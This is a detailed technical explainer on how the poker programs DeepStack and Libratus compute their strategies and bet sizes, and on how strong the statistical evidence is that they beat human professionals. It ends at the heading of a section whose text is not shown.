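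**The flop.** The opponent calls, which changes neither list and brings the pot to 600. The flop is the king of spades, the eight of diamonds and the four of spades, so DeepStack needs one more spade for a flush. It looks up the opponent's values for this flop and removes every pair that contains one of the three cards, leaving 1,176.

The opponent bets 430, a size that DeepStack's earlier calculation did not include. The lists again stay unchanged. DeepStack builds a new lookahead from a pot of 1,030 with 430 to call, and considers folding, calling, raising to 1,160 or 1,890, and going all-in. For each possible hand, the opponent in the calculation may take the stored value or play on. Wherever the betting could end without a fold, the program uses the turn network to estimate the values after each of the 49 possible next cards. It repeats this on each of the 1,000 rounds as the ranges change.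 It averages the last 500 rounds and, in this case, calls. Then it updates both lists for the call.

**The turn.** The card is the two of clubs, the pot is 1,460, and 1,128 pairs remain in DeepStack's range. The opponent checks. DeepStack can now solve to the end of the hand, so it no longer needs a network. It does group similar holdings on the river to save time. It can check, bet 730, bet 1,460 or go all-in. It bets 1,460 and updates the lists, and the opponent calls.

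The last card, the river, is the jack of hearts. DeepStack has missed its flush and has nothing better than an ace. The pot is 4,380, each player has 17,810 chips left, and the opponent checks again. For this final decision, DeepStack runs 2,000 iterations of CFR, treating each possible hand separately, and averages the last 1,000. Its options are to check, bet 2,190, 4,380 or 8,760, or go all-in.

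DeepStack will rarely win by checking with these cards, so the alternative is to bluff. How often it should bluff depends on all the other pairs of cards it could have played the same way. In the simple example from the last section, two in five bets should be bluffs when the bet is twice the pot. The solver finds the corresponding balance for this hand by spreading bluffs over the weak pairs of cards in DeepStack's range, including the ace and nine of spades. It might, for example, have DeepStack bet 8,760 with these two cards 30 percent of the time.

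## How does Libratus work?

Libratus uses a strategy for the whole game computed in advance, which DeepStack was designed to do without. Tuomas Sandholm, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and his doctoral student Noam Brown built the program in three modules. The first computes the advance strategy, called the blueprint, on a simplified version of the game. The second replaces the later part of the blueprint with a more detailed strategy during a hand. The third runs in the background during a match and adds responses to bets that the blueprint left out.

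Libratus's first module computed its strategy on an abstraction, and local best response had beaten such strategies by thousands of mbb per hand. Libratus therefore depended on its second and third modules to make up for the weaknesses of the first.

### The blueprint

According to Brown and Sandholm's short 2017 paper *Libratus*, the abstraction cut the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to about 10¹². The blueprint keeps every distinct combination of private and public cards separate in the first two betting rounds and groups combinations in the last two. An algorithm sorted the third round's 55 million combinations into 2.5 million groups of about 22 each, and the last round's 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million groups of about 1,900 each.

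Libratus uses the coarse parts of the blueprint only to estimate how much each holding is worth. It never plays the last round from them, which would be a bad idea because the pots are largest there.

Brown and Sandholm took most of the bet sizes from the fractions and multiples of the pot that the best entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition had used most. For the first few actions of a hand, an optimization algorithm adjusted the sizes until it could find no better ones nearby. The abstraction also included more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because rounding errors come from the opponent's bets. In *Science AMA Series*, an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) wrote that the program could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, while people typically bet between half the pot and the full pot.

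Libratus computed its blueprint without any records of human play. "We write the algorithm that computes the strategy," Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*, an announcement of the match. Brown and Sandholm say more broadly that their techniques use no expert knowledge of poker. That is true of the algorithms, but the list of bet sizes came from earlier poker programs.

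The team solved the abstraction with Monte Carlo CFR. Basic CFR goes through every decision point on every round of self-play, while the Monte Carlo version plays out one random deal at a time and visits only a small part of the game. In each simulated hand, one of the two players is the explorer. When the explorer has to act, the program tries every possible action and follows each one to the end of the hand. When the other player has to act, the program picks one action at random, using that player's current probabilities. The players swap roles for the next hand.

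Suppose the explorer has put 100 chips into the pot and can fold, call or raise. The program has never reached this point before, so it gives each action a probability of one third. It tries all three and finds that folding loses 100 chips, calling wins 50 and raising wins 200. Subtracting the average of 50 from each result gives regrets of −150 for folding, 0 for calling and +150 for raising. The next time the program reaches this point, it will raise, because raising is the only action with a positive total regret. The program also passes the average of 50 back to the explorer's previous decision, as the value of the action that led here.

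A single such result is unreliable, because the opponent may have been lucky or picked an unusual action. The errors average out over many hands, and the average regret approaches zero with high probability.

Brown and Sandholm then made the method faster by having it skip bad actions. Folding a pair of aces before the flop soon builds up a very negative regret, and there is little point in exploring it again every time. When an action's regret R falls below a negative threshold C, the program explores that action only with probability

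K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. If C is −1,000 and K is 1,000, for example, the program explores an action with a regret of −4,000 a quarter of the time. A minimum probability ensures that it never abandons an action completely, and it starts skipping only about halfway through the computation, when the regrets mean more. The change made the solver about three times as fast, so the team could afford a larger abstraction. The same idea had already gone into Baby Tartanian8, their winning program of 2016.

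Skipping also helps with a side effect of grouping cards. The abstraction discards some earlier information so that it can describe the current cards in more detail, which means many different histories lead to the same group. These histories share one strategy, which becomes a compromise between what would suit each of them best. Some of them arise only after a terrible play that neither side would make. Once the program mostly stops exploring such plays, these histories no longer distort the strategy for situations that do occur.

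In the first two rounds, Libratus plays almost entirely from the blueprint. If the opponent bets an amount that isn't in the blueprint, Libratus rounds it to a nearby size that is, as older programs did. The blueprint contains many bet sizes for these rounds, which keeps the rounding error small. Brown and Sandholm argue that solving the rest of the hand this early would usually not improve on the blueprint, because the solver would have to group cards that the blueprint treats separately.

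### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus builds a new model of the rest of the hand when the third round begins, or earlier if the betting is already over, for instance because a player is all-in. This model keeps every holding separate and includes many bet sizes. Libratus solves it to the end of the hand with the fast variant of CFR that had produced Cepheus. It then solves again each time the opponent bets, which is why Brown and Sandholm call the method nested subgame solving.

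The safe form of the method uses an idea from the Alberta group, in which the opponent can take a fixed payment for each hand they might hold instead of playing on. Poker programs had not used safe solving in competition because unsafe solving won more in direct play. Brown and Sandholm made several changes to improve its results.

The first change was to the payments. Alberta's method based each one on the program's existing strategy, so a poor strategy leads to generous payments that the solver can satisfy without playing much better than before. Libratus instead uses the blueprint's estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well.

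This works because a poor strategy can still give a good estimate. In their paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm solved a two-round version of hold'em and found that a perfect player in the worse seat loses about 37 mbb per hand. They also solved an abstraction with 0.02 percent as many situations. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for that seat by 112 mbb per hand, but the abstraction's estimate of the expected loss between two good players was 35 mbb, close to the correct value.

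With estimates, the old guarantee no longer holds, and the new strategy can turn out more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on the damage. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing its play only in the subgames it solves. Suppose that, for every holding in every such subgame, the estimate is within Δ of what the opponent could really earn against σ*. The strategy σ′ that the solver finds then satisfies

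exploitability of σ′ ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ.

The bound is 2Δ because the solver and the estimate can each contribute an error of up to Δ. The theorem assumes a solver that compares each payment with what the opponent could earn by playing on, and makes the worst of these comparisons as favourable to the program as possible. If it chose σ*, no holding would earn more than Δ above its payment, so the strategy it actually chooses can't let any holding earn more than that either. The payment itself may also be up to Δ too high. For example, if Δ is 10 and a holding that should earn 100 is estimated at 110, the solver might let it earn 120. Solving more subgames does not push the total above 2Δ, because the opponent's overall result is an average over holdings and subgames.

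The limit is hard to quantify for full hold'em because Δ is the largest error for any holding, not the average, and nobody could calculate σ* for the full game. The theorem also assumes that the solver finds the best worst case. Leaving the subgame unsimplified would ensure this, but Libratus allows only some bet sizes.

The match version also departed from the theorem by using unsafe solving when it first reached the third round, according to a note in the main Libratus paper. Brown and Sandholm justify this on the grounds that unsafe solving gives good results in some situations and needs less information in advance. Libratus used the safe method for every later solve in the hand. As with DeepStack, the proof supports the general approach but does not cover the exact program that played.

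#### Mistakes the opponent has already made

Another change accounts for the opponent's earlier mistakes. A seven and a two of different suits is considered the worst starting hand in heads-up hold'em, and a good player folds it at once. An opponent who still holds it in the third round has therefore already made a mistake. The older methods required the new strategy to do as well against this hand as against any other, which could force the program to play worse against hands the opponent was much more likely to have.

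Libratus adds the cost of the earlier mistake to the payment for that hand. The solver can then let the opponent earn a little more with the seven and two than before, as long as reaching this point with them remains a losing choice. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm describes this as giving back to the opponent what they have lost through mistakes.

In the coin game, playing with heads is a 50-cent mistake, so the payment for heads rises from zero to 50 cents, as it did under DeepStack's looser limit. If the program solves several subgames separately, it has to divide this credit among them. Suppose the coin game continues into one of two equally likely branches. If the program re-solves only one branch, it can add a full dollar to the payment there, because the owner reaches that branch only half of the time. If it re-solves both, it can add only 50 cents in each, because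 adding more would make playing with heads more profitable than selling.

In the two-round poker game, 1,755 different flops can follow the first round of betting, and dividing the credit safely among them leaves much of it unused. Brown and Sandholm tried multiplying the credits by 1,755, which weakened the guarantee but usually lowered exploitability. In one test, however, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, and a factor of 100,000 did worse than giving no credit at all.

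#### Bets of unexpected sizes

From the third betting round on, Libratus responds to the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding it. Suppose its current solution considered a check, a bet of $100 and a bet of $200, and the opponent bets $150. Libratus builds a new subgame that starts after the $150 bet. For each hand the opponent might hold, it sets a limit equal to the value of the best action in the previous solution. That action may be the $200 bet for a strong hand and the check for a weak one. If the solver can keep every hand from earning more than its limit, the opponent gains nothing by betting $150.

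Nearly the same argument justifies keeping DeepStack's stored values unchanged when the opponent bets, and both arguments are weaker when the missing bet size is much better than those considered. Brown and Sandholm found that a few good bet sizes are generally enough to make the values accurate.

Libratus also varies its bet sizes. The first time it solves a subgame in a hand, it picks a random percentage between 0 and 8 and increases or decreases all its bet sizes by that amount for the rest of the hand. A $1,000 bet can become anything from $920 to $1,080. This has little effect on the quality of the strategy, but human opponents who had worked out a response to one set of sizes would face a slightly different set in the next hand.

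A 2018 paper, *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, calls nested solving the "key breakthrough" behind Libratus. Tests against an older program, Baby Tartanian8, support this. The blueprint alone did no better than Baby Tartanian8, but the version with nested solving won clearly.

### Repairing the blueprint overnight

Libratus's obvious remaining weakness was that it rounded opponents' bet sizes in the first two betting rounds. A human team could try unusual sizes, see which ones Libratus handled badly, and use them again. The third module, the self-improver, used those bets to decide what to fix.

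During each day of the match, Libratus recorded which bet sizes its opponents, taken together, used most in the first betting round. It ranked a size higher the more often they used it and the farther it was from the nearest size in the blueprint. If the blueprint contained raises to $300 and $400, a raise to $350 would rank above an equally common raise to $310. Libratus then picked three sizes and computed a strategy for everything that could follow each one. The available computers could handle only about three with reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. If a calculation had come close enough to a solution by morning, Libratus added the new bet size and the responses to its blueprint.

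In most earlier work on learning in games, a program instead built a model of its opponent, looked for errors such as folding too often, and changed its own play to profit from them. This usually made the program exploitable too.

The self-improver used the opponents' bets mainly to decide where to spend computing time. It calculated responses to those bets with the same kind of equilibrium calculation as the rest of the blueprint, and the responses did not depend on the four players' mistakes. Sandholm calls the improvements "universal" because they should help against anyone who makes the same bet. The program did not use the time opponents took to act or the cards they held, even those revealed at the end of a hand.

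The team made a partial exception by also using a form of the calculation that left out the opponent's standard bet size. The usual form gave the opponent both a standard size and the new one, so the solver didn't assume that the opponent always chose the new size. Brown and Sandholm concede that leaving out the standard size is riskier and could be seen as exploitative, because the answer may be wrong for an opponent who bets the new size only with certain hands. They limited the risk by using the result only against opponents who chose the new size most of the time.

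The players noticed that the program was changing. Jason Les, one of the four, told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center that the team would think it had found a weakness and then "those exploits just disappeared". The self-improver was meant to do this, but Les's remark doesn't show that it was the cause. The random changes in bet size also made weaknesses harder to use twice, and some apparent weaknesses may have been runs of good luck. Brown and Sandholm's matches against Baby Tartanian8 compared versions with and without subgame solving but did not measure the self-improver's effect.

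### Tests on smaller games

Calculating exploitability for full no-limit hold'em takes too much computation, so Brown and Sandholm tested their methods on three smaller versions. Two end after the flop betting and differ in how much betting they allow. The third also includes the turn. In the first experiment, both players could use only two bet sizes, so there were no off-tree bets and the only weakness to repair was the grouping of cards. The program started with a blueprint and solved the rest of the hand once, when it reached the final round.

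| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| With unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| With safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was the best method in the small game, but in the large one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as before. Safe solving cut exploitability by more than three quarters in every game. The companion paper on subgame solving gives the three figures for the small game as 9.128, 0.5514 and 2.258, a tenth of the values given here. One of the papers probably has a misplaced decimal point, but the proportions are the same in both.

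The companion paper also shows that the failure would have been hard to predict. The blueprint for the large game in the table sorted about 1.3 million flop situations into 30,000 groups. With cruder blueprints of 200 or 2,000 groups, unsafe solving cut exploitability by more than three quarters. It failed only with the 30,000-group blueprint, which was the best of the three.

The individual changes had less consistent results. In the large game, Alberta's original method reduced exploitability from 41.4 to 23.1, but replacing its payments with estimates made the result worse, at 30.1, because the solver treated the estimates as exact. Suppose the payments for two holdings are 1 and 10. A solver that must keep the opponent's earnings within both limits will choose a strategy that lets the holdings earn 0.99 and 9.99 over one that lets them earn 1.01 and 0, although the second is far better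 if the estimates are even slightly uncertain. Brown and Sandholm therefore had the solver treat each payment as a random amount centred on the estimate. This reduced exploitability to 10.5, and adding credit for earlier mistakes lowered it to 9.8. In the three-round game, the estimates alone accounted for nearly all the improvement, reducing exploitability from 252 with Alberta's method to 76.

A second experiment tested responses to off-tree bets in another two-round game. Players could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's abstraction left out the three-quarter-pot bet. It did not group any cards. When the program used the leading rule for rounding the missing bet, it was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand, almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced its exploitability to 148 mbb per hand with the unsafe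 method and 119 with the safe one.

Leaving out one bet size between two others was enough to produce the larger figure. Most of the improvement came from calculating a response to the actual bet, and the choice between safe and unsafe solving mattered much less. Even Alberta's 2014 method reached 150 when adapted to use estimates in this way.

These games are small enough to measure because they leave out most of what makes hold'em large, so the figures can't be applied to Libratus. The results also didn't settle the argument in favour of safe solving. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that unsafe nested solving can do extremely badly in some cases but tends to perform better on average in practice.

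### How the design compares with DeepStack's

The Carnegie Mellon and Alberta teams arrived at the same central idea, which is to solve the rest of the hand again as play proceeds and calculate a response to the opponent's actual bet. To keep the new strategy consistent with the rest of the game, both programs use estimated values to limit what the opponent can win with each possible holding. Both rely on CFR and aim for an equilibrium instead of studying the opponent. Brown and Sandholm write that the DeepStack team developed its version "independently and concurrently".

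DeepStack and Libratus differ mainly in how they handle the parts of the game that are too large to solve during play. DeepStack looks a short way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the rest. Libratus takes its estimates from a stored strategy, called the blueprint, and has no neural network. Once it starts solving a hand, it always solves it through to the end.

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
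|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | Neural networks that estimate values | Blueprint strategy for the whole game |
| First two rounds | Solves a limited lookahead at each decision | Plays from the blueprint |
| Last two rounds | Solves to the end of the hand | Solves to the end of the hand |
| Off-tree bets | Responds to the exact size in every round | Rounds them in the first two rounds, then responds to the exact size |
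| Changes during a match | None | New bet sizes overnight, and small random changes to its own bets |
| Hardware for one hand | One graphics card | 50 supercomputer nodes |

If Libratus played the invented hand from the DeepStack section, it would look up its raise before the flop in the blueprint. When the opponent bet 430 chips into a pot of 600 on the flop, Libratus would treat the bet as the nearest size in the blueprint, perhaps 450, and look up the response to that. It would make its first new calculation when the turn card was dealt. If it picked a 5 percent increase in bet size for this hand, its half-pot bet into 1,460 chips would be about 767 instead of 730. If the opponent then raised by an unusual amount, Libratus would solve the rest of the hand again from that exact raise.

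In the first two rounds, DeepStack's play is only as good as its networks' estimates. Libratus avoids that source of error, but it has to round early bets and needs the self-improver to patch the worst gaps. Its later lookaheads also include more bet sizes than DeepStack's, which include two or three besides going all-in.

Brown and Sandholm list the credit for opponents' mistakes as another advantage over DeepStack, but the difference seems smaller than they suggest. DeepStack leaves the opponent's values unchanged after the opponent bets, so a holding for which the bet was a mistake keeps the value of the better action. This gives credit for the latest mistake, but not for mistakes earlier in the hand, which Libratus adds up.

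### How much computing Libratus used

Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Brown and Sandholm put the total computing time at about 25 million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core working for one hour. Experiments and evaluation took about 13 million of these, the blueprint 6 million, subgame solving 3 million, and the self-improver 3 million.

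Other accounts give a lower figure. Before the match, Carnegie Mellon announced that the team had used around 15 million core hours to build Libratus, compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* repeats the 15 million and adds that the work took two months. The figures are compatible if the 15 million includes experiments as well as the blueprint. The larger total also covers the match itself, and the team was still computing when Carnegie Mellon made its announcement. By then, the university said, the project had generated 2.5 petabytes of data.

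The supercomputing center also reports that Libratus used about 600 of the machine's nodes during the match. Each node was a separate computer with 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm say that the blueprint and the self-improver used 196 nodes and that the subgame solver used 50 for each game. Libratus played eight hands at once, two against each opponent, according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, which would bring the total to 596 nodes.

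The core hours also fit if they count all 28 cores in each node, although Libratus used only 14. Running 196 nodes around the clock for the 20 days of the match takes 2.6 million core hours, close to the 3 million for the self-improver. For the subgame solver, 3 million core hours on 400 nodes works out to about 13 hours a day. The players started at 11 in the morning and often finished after 10 at night. The separate accounts agree well even though the number of nodes changed. Carnegie Mellon University reported during the contest that the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center had assigned more of them. The center's directors wrote in *From the Directors* that Libratus took up roughly 80 percent of the machine's capacity.

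DeepStack needed far less computation. Its largest job, solving the training examples for the turn network, took a little over 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core hours. That is a quarter of what Libratus's blueprint took, although the processors were different. DeepStack also needed graphics cards for its flop examples and for training. The gap was much wider during play, when DeepStack used one gaming graphics card and Libratus used 50 nodes for each hand.

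## How good is the evidence that the two programs beat professionals?

A player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand of no-limit hold'em, while professionals consider one twentieth of a big blind per hand a sizable edge. The better player can therefore be behind after weeks of play. Both teams had to show that their program had won by more than luck could explain.

DeepStack's results give an idea of how much luck affects poker results. Moravčík and colleagues report its raw win rate over 44,852 hands with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±220 mbb per hand. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true long-run rate 95 times in 100. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing it to ±50 mbb, just enough to tell a sizable edge from none, would take almost 870,000 hands. A person playing 1,500 hands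 a day would need more than a year and a half.

### The dispute over Claudico

Carnegie Mellon ran into this problem in 2015, when its program Claudico played 80,000 hands against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all specialists in the two-player game. The match ran from 24 April to 8 May at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. The humans finished $732,713 ahead in play money. The big blind was $100, so they won about 92 mbb per hand. According to The Robot Report, Li won $529,033, Polk $213,671 and Kim $70,491, while Les lost $80,482.

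The two sides disagreed about what this meant. Spice and Watts (2015) announced a "statistical tie" on behalf of the university and the casino in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. Sandholm also called it a draw in the Los Angeles Times article *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*. Polk replied that the researchers would have taken a different attitude "if the shoe was on the other foot".

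Sam Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, was more generous to the players. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), he calls the result a relatively decisive win for them, statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a lead this large less than one time in ten, but more than one time in twenty. Researchers conventionally require less than one in twenty.

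Ganzfried's figures imply a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to nearly 200 mbb per hand in the humans' favour. The interval barely includes both an even contest and a margin twice as large as the actual one, so the lack of statistical significance does not make the match a tie.

The play also suggests that the humans were better. In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop, after putting in about half of its chips. It had rounded the opponent's raise down to a smaller size, so it looked up a strategy for having put in about 7,000 chips, when it had put in nearly 10,000. Claudico needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. Polk considered such rounding errors Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried notes that they were rare in any one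 hand but could add up against people who were looking for them.

### Mirrored deals

Both of Carnegie Mellon's matches used mirrored deals, also known as duplicate scoring, to reduce the role of luck. The organizers split the four humans into pairs. When one member of a pair received certain cards against the program, the program received the same cards against the other member.

In an example from Ganzfried, one player holds a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings and wins $5,000, which looks like good play. In the mirrored hand, the program has the aces and wins $10,000 from the player's partner, who has the kings. Both sides have now held the better cards once, and the program is $5,000 ahead.

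One member of each pair had to play in a separate room, because seeing the partner's screen would have given away the program's cards.

The method removes only some of the luck. If one player folds before the flop and the partner plays a huge pot with the mirrored cards, the two results hardly offset each other. The loss from a bluff that happens to run into a strong hand also counts in full. And the correction applies only to the pair's combined result. Polk and Les were partners in 2015 and together finished $133,189 ahead. Part of the gap between Polk's profit and Les's loss may have come from Polk getting the better cards.

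### How AIVAT subtracts luck

The Alberta group used a more powerful method called AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, *AIVAT*, 2018). After each random event in a hand, AIVAT compares an estimate of the program's prospects with the average over everything that could have happened. It then subtracts the difference from the result.

Suppose the last public card is about to be dealt, with a one-in-five chance of a spade that would complete the program's flush. An estimate made in advance predicts that the program will win 400 chips on average if a spade comes and lose 50 if it doesn't, for an overall average of +40. If a spade comes, luck has improved the program's prospects by 360 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 360 from its result for the hand. If no spade comes, AIVAT adds 90.

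| Chips | Spade (1 in 5) | No spade (4 in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | +500 | −100 | +20 |
| Correction | −360 | +90 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | +140 | −10 | +20 |

The average result stays at +20, but the gap between the two outcomes falls from 600 chips to 150. With less spread, it takes fewer hands to measure the average.

The average result stays correct even if the estimates are wrong. Suppose they absurdly valued a spade at −100 and any other card at +100, for an average of +60. The corrections would then be +160 and −40, which still average zero because spades come one time in five. The adjusted results would be +660 and −140, which still average +20. Bad estimates make the measurement noisier, but they don't bias it towards either player. The DeepStack study could therefore use DeepStack's own estimates to score its play without favouring it.

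Earlier methods corrected only for luck in the cards. AIVAT also corrects for luck in the program's random choices, which is possible because the researchers know the probabilities. If DeepStack bluffs 30 percent of the time with certain cards and the bluff comes at a bad moment, AIVAT replaces part of that loss with the average result of bluffing and checking.

It also averages over the private cards the program could have held. The opponent can't see those cards, so would have played the same way whatever they were. Suppose each player has put in 1,500 chips by the end of a hand, and DeepStack loses with a bluff. If two thirds of the hands DeepStack would have bet this way beat the opponent's cards, this averaging scores the result as a gain of 500 chips instead of a loss of 1,500. Luck in the human's choices remains, because nobody knows the probabilities with which the human makes them.

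Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of DeepStack's results, a measure of their spread, by 85 percent, so the same precision takes about 44 times fewer hands. The intervals published for the whole match imply a smaller reduction, to about 30 times fewer hands. When the researchers tested AIVAT on other programs, using estimates from a small abstraction, the standard deviation fell by 68 percent, which is equivalent to about ten times fewer hands.

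AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the estimates are fixed before anyone looks at the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately fitted the estimates to 10,000 hands that Pluribus had already played. They could make every player at the table appear to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could produce apparent proof both that a player had won and that the same player had lost.

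The DeepStack study doesn't seem to have this problem. The estimates came from the program that was playing, and the organizers told players at registration that AIVAT would decide the prizes. The adjusted result is also almost the same as the raw one.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals when they registered. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, and the matches ran from 7 November to 12 December 2016. The three best players who finished would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

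The group played 44,852 hands in all. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb per hand in actual chips and 486 ± 40 after AIVAT's adjustment. The raw margin is more than four standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical error that luck causes in the average), so the claim that DeepStack beat the group as a whole doesn't depend on AIVAT.

Claims about individuals do. Eleven people finished the 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline.

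| Opponent | DeepStack's margin in chips (mbb per hand) | DeepStack's adjusted margin (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 153 ± 633 | 170 ± 99 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 160 ± 576 | 207 ± 87 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
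| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Pol Dmit | 883 ± 793 | 1,008 ± 156 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 1,096 ± 962 | 618 ± 212 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Measured by chips won, DeepStack's lead is significant against only four of these eleven players, and Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy finished ahead of it. After the adjustment, DeepStack is ahead of all eleven, and significantly ahead of all but Sturc. Its lead over him, 70 ± 119, is compatible with an even match or a small edge for Sturc.

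Luck could explain why Sturc won about 1,545 big blinds and still counts as having lost. Sturc's raw and adjusted results differ by about two standard errors of the raw figure, and one or two of the 33 players should show a gap that large by chance.

#### Objections to the DeepStack study

The most important objection to the DeepStack study is that the opponents weren't good enough. Brown and Sandholm point out that the players did not specialize in the two-player game. Bowling conceded that Libratus had faced better players, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. The results also suggest that the players' skill varied widely. Sethi and Dmit lost more than 1,000 mbb per hand, when folding every hand would have lost them only 750. The study is good evidence that DeepStack was better than a broad group of professionals, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the best specialists.

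Another concern is that 22 of the 33 players did not finish, and six of them stopped before playing 100 hands. Only the top three finishers received money, so anyone who had fallen far behind had little reason to go on or to concentrate. This probably inflated the overall margin. Judging from the totals, the players who dropped out lost about 740 mbb per hand, while the finishers lost 394. The finishers' losses better reflect how DeepStack did against people who were trying, and they are still about eight times what professionals consider sizable.

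The prizes at least rewarded good play over luck, because players were ranked by AIVAT score and those who were behind could gain little from wild gambles. Players could have up to four games open at once, which may have hurt their concentration, but playing several games at once is common in online poker and few played more than two.

The matches were also short. Each player had 3,000 hands in which to find a weakness, while Claudico's opponents had 20,000 each and often stayed up after play to study the day's hands. DeepStack might have had flaws that a well-organized team would have found in a few weeks. Local best response, the test that had exposed weaknesses in the older programs, lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting that the DeepStack team tried. That result offers some reassurance, though a cleverer test might have done better.

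Burch and colleagues also report a smaller experiment in which players instead kept their chips from hand to hand until one of them had none left. DeepStack won 14 of these matches and lost 14. With the AIVAT adjustment, DeepStack's estimated chance of winning a match was 59 percent, give or take 2 points. The evidence in its favor from this experiment therefore comes entirely from the adjustment.

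### Libratus against four specialists

Libratus's match had nearly the opposite design, with a few very strong opponents and a great many hands. Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands at the Rivers Casino from 11 to 30 January 2017, each playing 1,500 a day for 20 days. Kim and Les had also played in the 2015 match. Spice (2017) reports in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that the players had agreed to a longer match than in 2015 to improve the chance of a significant result. The organizers fixed the number of hands in advance, so neither side could stop at a favourable moment.

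The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the other $120,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. If three players had finished $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000 ahead of the fourth, for example, they would have received an extra $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000. Every player therefore had a reason to keep losses down, even after the team had no hope of winning. They also studied and planned strategy together throughout the match, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

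Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in play money. The big blind was $100, so the win rate is:

- $1,766,250 ÷ $100 = 17,662.5 big blinds
- 17,662.5 ÷ 120,000 hands = 0.147 big blinds, or 147 mbb per hand

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced such a result about once in 5,000 matches. The p-value corresponds to a standard error of about 40 mbb per hand on Libratus's win rate of 147. Libratus was very probably the better player in this match, but its true edge could have been as low as about 70 or as high as about 230 mbb per hand, the limits of the 95 percent interval.

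#### Were the hands independent?

The p-value assumes that each hand is a separate draw from the same game, which isn't quite true because the humans learned during the match and Libratus repaired its strategy overnight. Brown and Sandholm say in a note that they give the p-value mainly to convey how much luck is involved.

The assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The true standard error would have to be about 75 mbb, rather than 40, for the result to miss the usual 95 percent threshold. Most of the luck in poker comes from the cards, which are reshuffled before every deal, so tiredness or learning seem unlikely to nearly double the error.

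#### Four opponents

A more serious limitation is that Libratus played only four opponents. The p-value accounts for the luck of the cards but not for the choice of players. More hands against the same four would not have shown how Libratus would have done against someone with a different style.

Li and Polk, who had won the most against Claudico, did not play in 2017. In early 2015, Polk had published a ranking of specialists with himself first, Kim second, Li third and Les somewhere in the top ten. Ganzfried warns that such lists are subjective, although other players also put Polk first.

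Still, the four were not a weak team. Before the match, betting sites offered odds of 4 to 1 to 5 to 1 against Libratus, so gamblers expected the humans to win. Kim, second on Polk's list, did best of the four but also lost. Les said afterwards in Communications of the ACM, "I thought it would be a lot closer".

Brown and Sandholm also write that Libratus beat each of the four professionals individually. Each did lose chips overall, but these individual results are weaker evidence than the total because mirrored deals correct for the luck of the cards only in the combined result of each pair.

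#### Tired players

Bowling questioned whether people are at their best when they play continuously for nearly a month. It is a fair point, since the players worked long days against a computer that doesn't get tired. Nobody measured how much fatigue affected their play.

The 2015 match makes it unlikely that fatigue explains the result. The players had almost the same daily workload then, about 1,500 hands a day for 13 days, and Kim told the Los Angeles Times near the end that "we all just want to wrap up", but they still won. Between the two matches, the result moved by nearly 240 mbb per hand in the computer's favour. The extra week of play in the later match may have contributed, but it would have had to harm the players' performance extraordinarily to account for most of that change.

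### Why 486 and 147 cannot be compared

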